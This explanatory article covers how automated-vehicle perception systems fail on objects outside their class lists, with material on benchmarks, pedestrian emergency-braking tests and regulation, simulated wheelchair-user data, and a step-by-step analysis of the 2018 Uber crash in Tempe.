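# How perception systems fail on things they were never built to detect

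## What a detection target is, and four ways a system fails without one

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into a description of the machine's surroundings. In an automated car, it uses camera images, radar echoes and lidar returns (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) to produce a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". The labels come from a fixed set, the *class list*, which engineers choose before they train the system. Roads hold many things that such a list doesn't cover, such as a mattress, a loose horse or a fire hose across a lane. Each of these belongs to an *unmodelled category*, and the system has no correct label for it.

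When a perception system encounters something it was never built to detect, it may report nothing, report the wrong thing, or report something vague that the rest of the software treats as harmless, depending on its design. A well-known case is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Other machines that sort their input into fixed classes have the same weakness, but the evidence is richest for road vehicles because researchers publish driving datasets with their class lists and public agencies investigate the crashes.

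### From sensor to action

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of separate modules. Sensors collect raw data, and a perception module finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts how those objects will move over the next several seconds. A planning module then generates a trajectory for the car, and a control layer turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

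Perception has several steps. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car, close to the kerb. Detection marks off a region of the camera image and a cluster of lidar points as an object. Classification labels the object "cyclist". Tracking links this detection to earlier ones, so that the system has one object with a history instead of a new object in every frame. *Path prediction* uses that history to estimate where the object will move next, and the planner slows the car or leaves room.

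The label matters for path prediction because it implies how an object is likely to move. In the Boston and Singapore traffic recorded for *nuScenes* (2020), a widely used driving dataset, moving pedestrians averaged 1.3 metres a second, bicycles 4 and cars 6.6. A path predictor that relies on a wrong label will start from the wrong speed and manner of moving.

Later modules receive little else. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that object detectors typically output a box and a class label and leave out the context of the scene. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes a joint system for perception and path prediction, gives position, velocity, acceleration and distance as examples of what passes between modules. Such compact outputs help engineers trace an error to one module, but later modules inherit earlier errors and often have no raw data to check them against.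 Newer end-to-end systems train the stages together, so the stages can share more than a box and a label. This makes the system less dependent on the class list, but if the training data lacks a situation, developers still have little reason to expect a good response to it.

### What makes something a detection target

A *detection target* is a kind of thing or situation that a system is explicitly built to find. To make something a target, developers need a definition, labelled examples, a measure of success, a test and a planned response.

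The definition settles borderline cases for the people who label the data. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection*, the rules of a public benchmark, describes each of its 26 categories. Its "regular vehicle" category, for instance, covers any conventionally sized passenger vehicle that carries people and cargo.

Labelled examples take far more work. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how 1,000 driving scenes were labelled. Annotators at Scale AI drew a three-dimensional box around each object in two frames per second of driving. They gave each box one of 23 classes, along with attributes for visibility, activity and pose. The dataset team then checked the class and size of every tracked object and the position of every box. They also rendered videos of the scenes, which revealed several objects that the annotators had missed. Reviewers can find a missing box this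 way because they know which kinds of object should have one.

The two most important quantities to measure are the *detection rate*, the share of real targets that the system finds, and the number of *false alarms*, reports of a hazard where there is none. A developer can nearly always improve one by worsening the other, by changing how confident the system must be before it reports an object. Average precision, the usual score for one class, summarises that trade-off in a single number. Developers test the system on labelled scenes that they kept out of training. Whoever builds the car decides the planned response, such as yielding, keeping a certain distance or stopping.

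A category can have some of these and still not be a detection target. The nuScenes team cut its 23 annotated classes to 10 for the detection benchmark, merging similar ones and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Wheelchairs, strollers, animals, debris, ambulances, police cars and "personal mobility", which covers things like scooters, all became "void". The *data card nuScenes* lists 503 annotations for wheelchairs, 1,072 for strollers, 787 for animals and 3,016 for debris, against 208,240 for adult pedestrians. The cut is understandable, because a few hundred boxes are a poor basis for training or scoring a detector. But the cut-off depends on how often a thing appeared in the recordings, regardless of how severe a collision with it would be. A car on the road may well use a longer list of classes than this research benchmark.

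### Ordinary misses and missing categories

A system that has a class for bicycles but fails to find a particular bicycle has made an ordinary miss. These misses can be frequent and serious. PointPillars, an early lidar detector used as a baseline for nuScenes, had an average precision of 68.4% for cars, 59.7% for pedestrians and 1.1% for bicycles.

The bicycle score was very low, and seeing it led the team to look for the reason. When they counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, the score rose to 30%, which suggested that much of the trouble came from parked, half-hidden bicycles elsewhere. The same benchmark gives no score for wheelchairs, so there was nothing to prompt a similar investigation, and a detector could miss every wheelchair without losing its place in the ranking.

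### Four forms of failure

*Ignored as background.* If a roll of grey carpet falls from a van, the detector may treat it as road surface and report an empty lane to the planner. Detectors have to discard most of their input, such as sky, trees and tarmac. Many have a "background" class for this, which developers train on regions that contain no listed object. Developers also set a confidence threshold below which the software drops a detection. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) note in *FindMeIfYouCan* that developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best score on the known classes. In one standard test of unknown objects, a detector trained on driving scenes produced no detections in 59% of the images.

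Missing an obstacle may be worse than mislabelling it. In *UNCOVER*, Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) argue that a car may plan much the same manoeuvre whether an obstacle's traffic label is right or wrong, but it cannot plan around something that never reached the planner. The point about labels holds for a box lying in the road, but less well for something that moves.

*Forced into the nearest known class.* A loose horse trots along the lane, and the system labels it a motorcycle. Path prediction extends its course straight ahead, and the horse bolts sideways. The mechanism is plainest in a *closed-set classifier*, which must give every input one of its known classes. For each region of an image, a common type of detector divides a total probability of 1 among its *N* classes and the background:

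*p* + *p*(class 1) + … + *p*(class *N*) = 1

No share is left for "an object, but none of these". *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) shows what this can lead to. Given a picture of an elephant, a detector trained on 20 everyday classes that did not include elephants output "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. Dhamija and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect the background class to absorb such objects, because the world contains endless kinds of object and training can sample only a few. Resemblance seems to affect which error occurs. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors more often mistake unknown objects for known ones when the two look alike, and more often ignore them when they do not.

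*Given a harmless fallback class.* Many class lists include a *fallback class*, a catch-all such as "other" or "unknown". The robotaxi company Waymo has "Other Vehicle", "Other Ground" and "Undefined" among the classes of its public research dataset, and its list for camera images ends with "Static" and "Dynamic". In Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, "dynamic" covers movable bins, buggies, bags, wheelchairs and animals, as Schmarje and colleagues report. A label that groups a bin with a wheelchair user gives a planner little information, but it at least records that something is there. The danger is in how the rest of the system interprets the label. For example, engineers tired of a car that brakes for drifting leaves might set path prediction to assume that anything labelled "other" stays still. If a man then rolled into the lane on a low trolley, the car would detect him,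 label him "other" and drive on, predicting that he would not move.

A system can recognise an object without modelling its state, behaviour or setting. Suppose a police officer stands at a junction with one hand raised. The system labels her a pedestrian and correctly predicts that she will stay put. Every entry in its output is correct, yet it drives past her signal. The nuScenes benchmark illustrates how this comes about, because its ten classes include police officers and construction workers under "pedestrian". Developers can make some states detectable by labelling them as attributes, which nuScenes also scores, but the attributes are a fixed list too.

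### Why average accuracy does not show the gap

The headline score of most detection benchmarks is a mean of the average precision (AP) of each class:

mean AP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP*ₙ*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of classes in the list. The nuScenes Detection Score adds measures of error in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, and Fong and colleagues point out that each of its parts is also an average over the classes. An unlisted category contributes no term to any of these averages. Collecting more test scenes does not change this if the people labelling them use the same list.

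An object that the system ignores as background doesn't affect the score, because the test set has no box for it. If the system forces the object into a known class, the score may drop, because the false "motorcycle" can count as a false alarm. But Dhamija and colleagues observe that the standard tests lump such errors together with false alarms from random background texture, so a developer sees slightly lower precision and no sign of a missing category. The effect of a fallback class depends largely on the scoring rules. If the annotators also used "other", the system's "other" counts as correct. If the benchmark doesn't score that class, the label has no effect. The oddest case is the traffic officer, who counts as a successful detection.

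Measuring the gap requires labelled examples of objects outside the list. *Open-set detection* means finding objects of known classes while also reporting objects that belong to none of them. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) placed ladders, office chairs, cardboard boxes and shopping carts on or beside real roads, recorded other unlisted objects they came across in ordinary driving, and labelled them all "outlier". The best model's overlap with the true labels was 58.35% for known classes in ordinary scenes and 1.07% for outliers. Both false alarms and misses lower this measure. The benchmark counts unlisted objects as outliers only if they are on or right next to the drivable surface. It labels those further off, such as benches and bus shelters, "other-object" and does not score them.

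Labelling every unknown object in a set of images is also hard. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) presents a relabelled set with more than four times as many annotations of unknown objects as the original. Anyone who tested detectors with the original labels was checking them against a small part of what the images contained.

### Sensor limits and response faults

Two other causes can produce the same crash, and adding classes to the list fixes neither. One is a sensor that cannot pick the object up. For example, a black tyre in an unlit lane beyond the reach of the headlights can return too few laser pulses to stand out from the road. A reasonable test for distinguishing this from a missing category is whether the system would have found a listed object of the same size and colour in the same spot. If it would not, the fault lies with the sensor or the conditions. On the night scenes in nuScenes,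 the mean average precision of a lidar detector was 36% lower than on all scenes, and that of two camera detectors was 55% and 58% lower. Poor light explains only part of these drops, because night scenes also contain few objects and are harder to label.

Sensor limits also affect the tests. The nuScenes team discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away, so the benchmark omits some objects that its lidar and radar missed. Fong and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a camera-only system loses marks for objects that lidar or radar detected but no camera could see.

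The other cause comes at the end of the chain, when the planner responds badly to a hazard that perception has described correctly. For example, a car identifies a fire engine behind it, stops as its designers intended, and blocks the only lane. This can happen even if "fire engine" is already on the class list and has an excellent detection rate.

Perception benchmarks are poor at exposing such faults, even when the test includes a planner. Since 2020, nuScenes has included a measure that runs the same planner on the detector's output and on the human labels, then compares the two plans. A score of zero means the detector did as well as the labels. If the planner handles fire engines badly, it does so in both runs, and the score stays at zero. A wheelchair missing from both the labels and the detector's output also creates no difference between the plans.

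## Pedestrian detection: what a named class makes possible

"Pedestrian" appears on nearly every class list for road vehicles. Researchers have published labelled images of pedestrians for more than twenty years, safety organisations drive cars at pedestrian dummies on test tracks, and the US government has written a minimum standard for braking in time. Detectors still miss people, and in some tests they miss them most of the time. But because the class exists, testers can count the misses, publish them by make and model, and press the manufacturer to do better.

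A named class is less helpful for detecting unusual pedestrians. A wheelchair user, someone using a walking frame and someone drunk and asleep in the road are all pedestrians in the ordinary sense, but a dataset may contain very few of them, label them as something else or exclude them from scoring.

### Datasets and miss rates

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, in *X-World* (2021), name 18 image collections that researchers have used to train and test systems that recognise people. They include the INRIA set of 2005, Caltech's of 2012 and EuroCity Persons of 2019. With labelled images, a tester can calculate a miss rate:

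miss rate = missed pedestrians / labelled pedestrians = 1 − detection rate

Developers can make a detector miss fewer pedestrians by accepting more false alarms, so researchers compare detectors at the same false alarm rate. The Caltech benchmark, for example, averages the miss rate over settings ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

If annotators also record each pedestrian's age group, skin tone or mobility aid, a tester can work out the miss rate for each group separately. The detector's own class list can stay as it is. Small groups are a problem, though, because the margin of error depends on the number of examples, *n*. For a true miss rate *p*, it is roughly

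± 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a miss rate of 20%, the margin of error is 4 percentage points for 400 examples and 16 for 25 examples, which is too wide to reveal most differences between groups. In video datasets, the number of annotations overstates the number of distinct people, because the same person is labelled in many frames. At two labelled frames a second, one wheelchair user who stays in view for ten seconds would account for about 20 of the 503 wheelchair annotations in nuScenes.

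Claims about group differences also need checking against the task that researchers measured. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru for its claim that pedestrian detection is less accurate for women and for people with darker skin. That study tested commercial software that guessed gender from photographs of faces. It is a good reason to run the same comparison on pedestrian detectors, but it doesn't show whether their accuracy differs between these groups.

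The evidence on lighting is more direct and comes from crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has studied automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. According to its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, AEB systems that brake for pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads.

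### Braking tests and the US rule

IIHS ratings now give more weight to performance at night. Buyers can look up the result for each car. IIHS's *2025 Honda CR-V* page lists the standard pedestrian system as "acceptable", the second-highest of four grades. In Europe, the consumer programme Euro NCAP runs braking tests with pedestrian and cyclist dummies.

The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has gone further and set a legal minimum. Its 2024 rule, FMVSS 127, requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles ahead and for pedestrians. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* reports that 6,272 pedestrians died in US crashes in 2019, up from 4,302 in 2010, and that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. NHTSA began work on the pedestrian tests in 2011 by identifying the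 most common kinds of pedestrian crash. It then studied what size a test mannequin should be and how its arms and legs should move, and published a draft procedure in 2019.

Under the final rule, a car must avoid touching the mannequin in daylight and in darkness. It must also pass tests for false activation, so a manufacturer can't comply by making the car brake at everything. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the system must brake for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph and for a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and it must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. NHTSA expects the whole rule to save at least 362 lives a year.

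The rule gives large manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply and small ones a year longer, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The agency is still asking for comments, and the 2029 deadline stands unless it adopts the change, although its headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound settled. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

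The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors and Toyota, had already sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the group considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and says the rule would make cars drive unpredictably. Safety campaigners object to the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, who find it odd that the same department is hurrying to deploy automated vehicles that rely on automatic braking.

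NHTSA's test results support the carmakers' claim that current systems cannot yet meet the standard. They also support the other side's case, because they show that new cars perform poorly in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths occur.

If the rule survives, manufacturers will clearly be responsible for these failures, because they certify their own vehicles and cannot legally sell a model that cannot comply. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency gave the prospect of such models being kept off the market as a reason for the delay. NHTSA also investigates false alarms. Land Line describes an investigation, open since May 2023, into Freightliner trucks that braked for no apparent obstacle, with 18 complaints on file.

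Rating cars on pedestrian braking depends on someone writing the test. NHTSA had planned to require pedestrian braking for its five-star consumer rating from the 2026 model year, but delayed this until 2027 at the carmakers' request. Jalopnik's *Feds Back Off On Pretending To Care About Pedestrian Safety* reports that the delay came about because the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedure, so manufacturers had nothing to certify their cars against.

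The federal rule gives cyclists less protection because it names only vehicles ahead and pedestrians. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) quotes Ken McLeod of the League of American Bicyclists, who welcomed the proposal but complained that it again left cyclists out of vehicle safety testing. Many cars detect cyclists, but the rule doesn't require manufacturers to show how well.

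### The reflective clothing test

In January 2025 IIHS published a test of whether clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see also helps automatic braking. The researchers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the car's path. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) describes the four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, and black clothes with reflective strips placed much like those on a road worker's uniform. The researchers repeated the runs with no road lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level federal guidance recommends.

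Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one. When the dummy wore reflective strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down in any lighting. When it wore the reflective jacket, the Honda hit it every time.

The reflective clothing, which got most of the coverage, can't account for all of the Honda's failures. If IIHS divided the runs evenly among the four outfits, the two reflective ones made up half of them. For its overall hit rate to be 84%, the Honda must also have hit the dummy in about two-thirds of the runs with plain black or white clothes.

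The Honda CR-V had done well in the separate night ratings IIHS gave before 2024, earning "advanced", one grade below the Forester's "superior" (Carrier Management, 2025). IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. The standard test dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and a manufacturer that tunes its system to pass has little reason to test it on a road worker's uniform. A good score is evidence about people who resemble the dummy, in conditions that resemble the test, but it can be weak evidence about anyone else.

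Three cars at one speed are a small sample, and the crash counts don't show what caused the crashes. The camera may have failed to pick out the dummy, the software may have given it too low a confidence score, or the system may have detected it and braked too late. Honda's and Mazda's engineers can investigate the cause because the failure is specific and repeatable. IIHS already had the dummy, the track and earlier ratings for comparison, so it mainly had to change the dummy's clothes.

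### Who falls outside the class

A pedestrian class can leave people out in several ways. Its definition may exclude them. The software in the 2018 Uber crash, for example, did not treat people away from crosswalks as pedestrians. Annotators may give them a separate class that the benchmark then leaves out, as happened to wheelchair users in nuScenes. Or the definition may include them, but the training images may contain too few of them for the detector to learn what they look like.

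This last problem is likely to affect the detection of people lying in the road. Annotators would probably label them as pedestrians, but a detector that has learned mostly from people standing and walking may not recognise a low, horizontal shape. The nuScenes labels record posture but combine sitting and lying down in one attribute, so a tester using only those labels couldn't distinguish someone sitting on a bench from someone who had collapsed in the road.

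Images of people with disabilities are scarce in large-scale vision datasets. Zhang and colleagues overstated this in 2021 when they wrote that such people were entirely absent, since nuScenes, one of the 18 datasets they name, includes some wheelchair users. They also point out that combinations of rare conditions are rarer still. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair and one recorded encounter in 200 is a near-collision at night, a fleet would have to record around 100,000 encounters to capture one nighttime near-collision with a wheelchair user, assuming the two are independent.

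Recognising a wheelchair user also matters for what the machine does next. Zhang and colleagues describe an incident at the University of Pittsburgh in October 2019, soon after Starship Technologies introduced delivery robots there. A robot waiting to cross stopped on the kerb ramp, as it routinely did, and a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair could not get from the road onto the pavement. She had to wait in moving traffic, and the company paused the service. The robot needed not only to detect her as a person but also to leave the ramp clear.

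### X-World and the missing examples

Zhang and colleagues simulated wheelchair and cane users because filming enough of them in real traffic would be slow, expensive and intrusive. They started from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that had 28 pedestrian figures, none with a mobility aid. They designed 28 wheelchairs and canes that could be attached to any of the figures, and adjusted how the figures moved so that a cane user might sweep the cane from side to side or tap it on the ground.

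The team then recorded forty hours of simulated travel through five towns in varied weather and light. Four cameras showed the view from a car and two showed the view from a pavement delivery robot. This produced 72,000 labelled images with 224,951 pedestrians, including 18,803 wheelchair users and 25,575 cane users. For comparison with the real world, the team labelled 383 images, mainly from YouTube videos. These images included 264 people in wheelchairs and 209 with canes.

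They tested Mask R-CNN, a widely used model that outlines each object it finds. At first the model had a single class for people. The simulator had recorded which pedestrians used which aid, so the team could score each group separately, ignoring the others. The table gives average precision in simulation for models trained on two established datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and Cityscapes (European streets), before and after training on X-World images.

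| Training images | Other pedestrians | Cane users | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 30.2 | 36.0 | 8.9 |
| COCO and X-World | 62.8 | 47.4 | 31.3 |
| Cityscapes | 19.4 | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| Cityscapes and X-World | 63.0 | 48.0 | 31.5 |

Badly drawn outlines also lower these scores, so they are not detection rates, but the differences between groups are still very large. Extra examples more than tripled the COCO model's score for wheelchair users, but the score for other pedestrians rose by more points, so the gap grew from about 21 points to 31.

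Zhang and colleagues next gave the model separate classes for wheelchair users, cane users and the aids themselves. The benefit was limited. The score for wheelchair users was about 38 in unfamiliar towns, but fell to between 26 and 30 when the test included wheelchair designs not seen in training. The model sometimes mistook wheelchairs for two-wheeled vehicles. The score for canes stayed below 1 even with ample examples. A white cane is only a few pixels wide at a distance, but it is a useful clue that its user may cross more slowly or pause to feel for the kerb.

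Training on simulated images alone transferred poorly to real photographs. A COCO model trained further on only simulated images scored 5.1 for real wheelchair users, down from 22.5 before that training. Training on real X-World images instead raised the original score to 28.2, and a mixture of real and simulated images raised it to 30.3. But the mixture lowered the score for other pedestrians from 48.8 to 38.5. With so few real images, these figures are rough, but they suggest that simulation works best as a supplement to real examples.

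### What later work adds

The X-World results date from 2021 and use a model published in 2017, so they are a poor guide to how well a car sold in 2026 detects a wheelchair user. In 2026, Ibrahimi and colleagues studied human attention instead of machine detection, tracking where 1,272 online participants looked in scenarios about automated vehicles. Participants paid less attention to people with reduced mobility than to other demographic groups, even though they broadly endorsed fairness and diversity as values for such vehicles. A laboratory session with data science experts supported the result.

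This could help explain how gaps arise, since people choose the classes, label the images and decide what to test. The link is indirect, because glancing at a scenario is different from following written instructions to label a street scene. On detection systems themselves, Ibrahimi and colleagues rely on a 2019 report from the AI Now Institute, a US research group. They cite its warning that a system trained without images of mobility aids may fail to classify their users as pedestrians, and its point that developers lack measures designed to reveal this.

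Such a measure can be simple. X-World shows that testers can find the gap in a system with only one class for people if the wheelchair users in the test images are labeled. On a track, the equivalent would be running the IIHS test with a dummy seated in a wheelchair or lying across the lane, built so that cameras and radar respond to it as they would to a person. A car tested only with upright dummies can earn a good pedestrian rating even if no one has checked whether it would stop for someone in a wheelchair or lying in the road.

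## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, step by step

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo XC90. A human operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if needed. The road was dry and the street lamps were on. There was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing.

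The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. The software had a pedestrian class but never assigned it to her, so the crash isn't a pure case of a system lacking the right category. It is useful because the car logged each label and predicted path, which lets us trace how a few design rules turned an unstable label into a series of wrong predictions.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained those logs and a playback of the sensor data from Uber. It published a timeline in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also covers the operator and the company.

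### What the car recorded

The car had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and a set of cameras. The software combined their data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then gave most objects a goal based on what that kind of object normally does. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. The software used this goal and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to predict where it might go next.

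Herzberg came from the car's left. The car was in the right-hand lane, so she had to cross the start of two left-turn lanes and then the left through lane before she reached that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Static |
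| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software registers an emergency |
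| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had been slowing since about 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

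The text and the table of the automation report disagree about the first label. In the table, the system first labeled Herzberg "vehicle", based on radar data, 5.6 seconds before impact, which matches the NTSB's final report. In the text, it initially classified her as "other", which may refer to the first lidar detection 0.4 seconds later. The difference hardly affects the outcome, but the handover between the two sensors shows a weakness, because the software treated the lidar detection as a new object with no known velocity even though the radar had already given an estimate of her speed.

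### Four design rules that combined

Under the first rule, the software gave objects in the fallback class, "other", no goal and assumed that they would stay where they were. It considered them possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. 5.2 seconds before impact, Herzberg was still in the turn lanes, where a stationary object would have posed no threat. The NTSB explains that the software assigned no goal because an unknown object's direction would also be unknown. It makes sense not to guess a direction in that case, but that is a poor reason to predict that the object won't move. A more cautious design could, for example, slow the car until the object's movement is clear.

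Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. Her movement would have been clearer if the software had kept using that history. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as treating her as a "brand new object" each time. Her label changed several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, and five times outside that period.

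Rough arithmetic shows how much information this threw away. A person walking at 1.3 metres a second, the average for moving pedestrians in nuScenes, covers about 4 metres in three seconds. That is roughly the width of a lane on Mill Avenue, and enough to show clearly that the person is crossing. In a tenth of a second, the same person covers 13 centimetres. When the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, it had no usable history, and a tenth of a second later it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. With so little sideways movement to go on, the software seems to have relied on the goal it assigned to a bicycle in a lane, which was to ride along that lane.

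Losing the history therefore led to two kinds of wrong prediction. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, each time the label changed, the software predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's lane. If the new label lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the software predicted that she would move parallel to the car. It didn't place her partly in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, or fully in its path until 1.2 seconds before.

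Under a third rule, the software gave pedestrians no explicit goal if they were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict their path from their observed velocity, but only while it kept labeling them as pedestrians.

The last rule, which Uber called action suppression, took effect once the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³. The software held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the danger remained after that second and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake up to those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, rather than brake up to the limits just to make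 the impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That was a real problem for an experimental system, since needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. But the delay also applied to true alarms, when there was the least time to spare.

The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard during the one-second suppression period, but the car did not signal to her that the period had started. METRO Magazine, covering the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrects the time to 1.2 seconds and records an audible alert, which sounded only after suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

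### Did the software consider jaywalking?

The NTSB's automation report contains the much-quoted line "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the same sentence, the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Taken literally, this would mean the software could recognise people as pedestrians only near crosswalks.

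The rest of the report doesn't support that reading. It describes how the software could predict a path for pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk, which it could not do if it never labelled them as pedestrians. The NTSB states in its final report that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. Neither report describes a rule that made the label depend on a crosswalk.

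The software therefore failed in two ways. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, although it had that class, and the class had no goal for someone crossing mid-block. Adding the missing goal alone would not have changed the software's predictions, because the goal would have applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians. If the software had instead labelled her a pedestrian at 4.2 seconds and kept that label, it could have used her observed velocity to predict that she would walk into the car's lane, even without the goal. On this reasoning, the failure to classify her did more harm that night.

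The missing goal would have mattered more if the label had alternated between "pedestrian" and something else. Each time the label returned to "pedestrian", the software would have had neither a goal nor a history for her.

The NTSB doesn't explain why the classification was so unstable, beyond noting that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The bicycle probably contributed, because the class list had separate entries for pedestrians and bicyclists, and someone pushing a bicycle looks partly like each but moves like a pedestrian. "Bicycle" reasonably described part of what the sensors detected, but the goal the system attached to that label was wrong.

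Uber knew that people crossed roads mid-block. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during testing, and on the company's training course they practised with motorised dummies that simulated them. But Uber had not given its path prediction a rule for jaywalkers. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. The car was also within its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. Uber permitted tests on this mapped route at night and at up to 45 mph.

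### How much room the car had to stop

The calculations below use speeds and limits from the NTSB reports, but the results are not the NTSB's own. When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.2 metres a second. At constant speed, it would cover this distance in the remaining 1.2 seconds:

19.2 × 1.2 ≈ 23 m

Braking at a constant 7 m/s², the most the software could use, the car would need:

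19.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 m

But the software could not apply that much braking at once. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration or braking changes, and Uber limited it to 5 m/s³, so the braking would take 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum. During that time the car would travel:

19.2 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 ≈ 24.6 m

The car would still be moving at 14.3 metres a second, and stopping from that speed would take another 14.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 14.6 metres. The total stopping distance is about 39 metres, well over the 23 available.

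Under Uber's limits, the car could not have stopped in time even without the one-second delay. If it had begun to brake immediately, it would still have reached Herzberg at about 34 mph, compared with the actual 39, because the jerk limit made the braking build up so slowly.

The car itself could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road according to Tempe police. At that rate, it would stop from 43 mph in about 20 metres. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might just have stopped it in time if the brakes had responded instantly. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so a collision was still possible, but at a much lower speed.

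When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 107 metres from her, travelling at 44 mph, and needed only about 41 metres to stop, even with the jerk limit. Steady braking at 1.8 m/s², about a quarter of the permitted maximum, would have stopped it in time. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was still about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the left lane. Stopping within Uber's limits would then have taken about 42 metres, so a correct prediction could still have prevented the crash.

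The car didn't need to stop completely to avoid Herzberg, because she was moving out of its way. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which came with the car, with 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. In all of them, the system would have begun braking about 1.4 seconds before the impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software registered an emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

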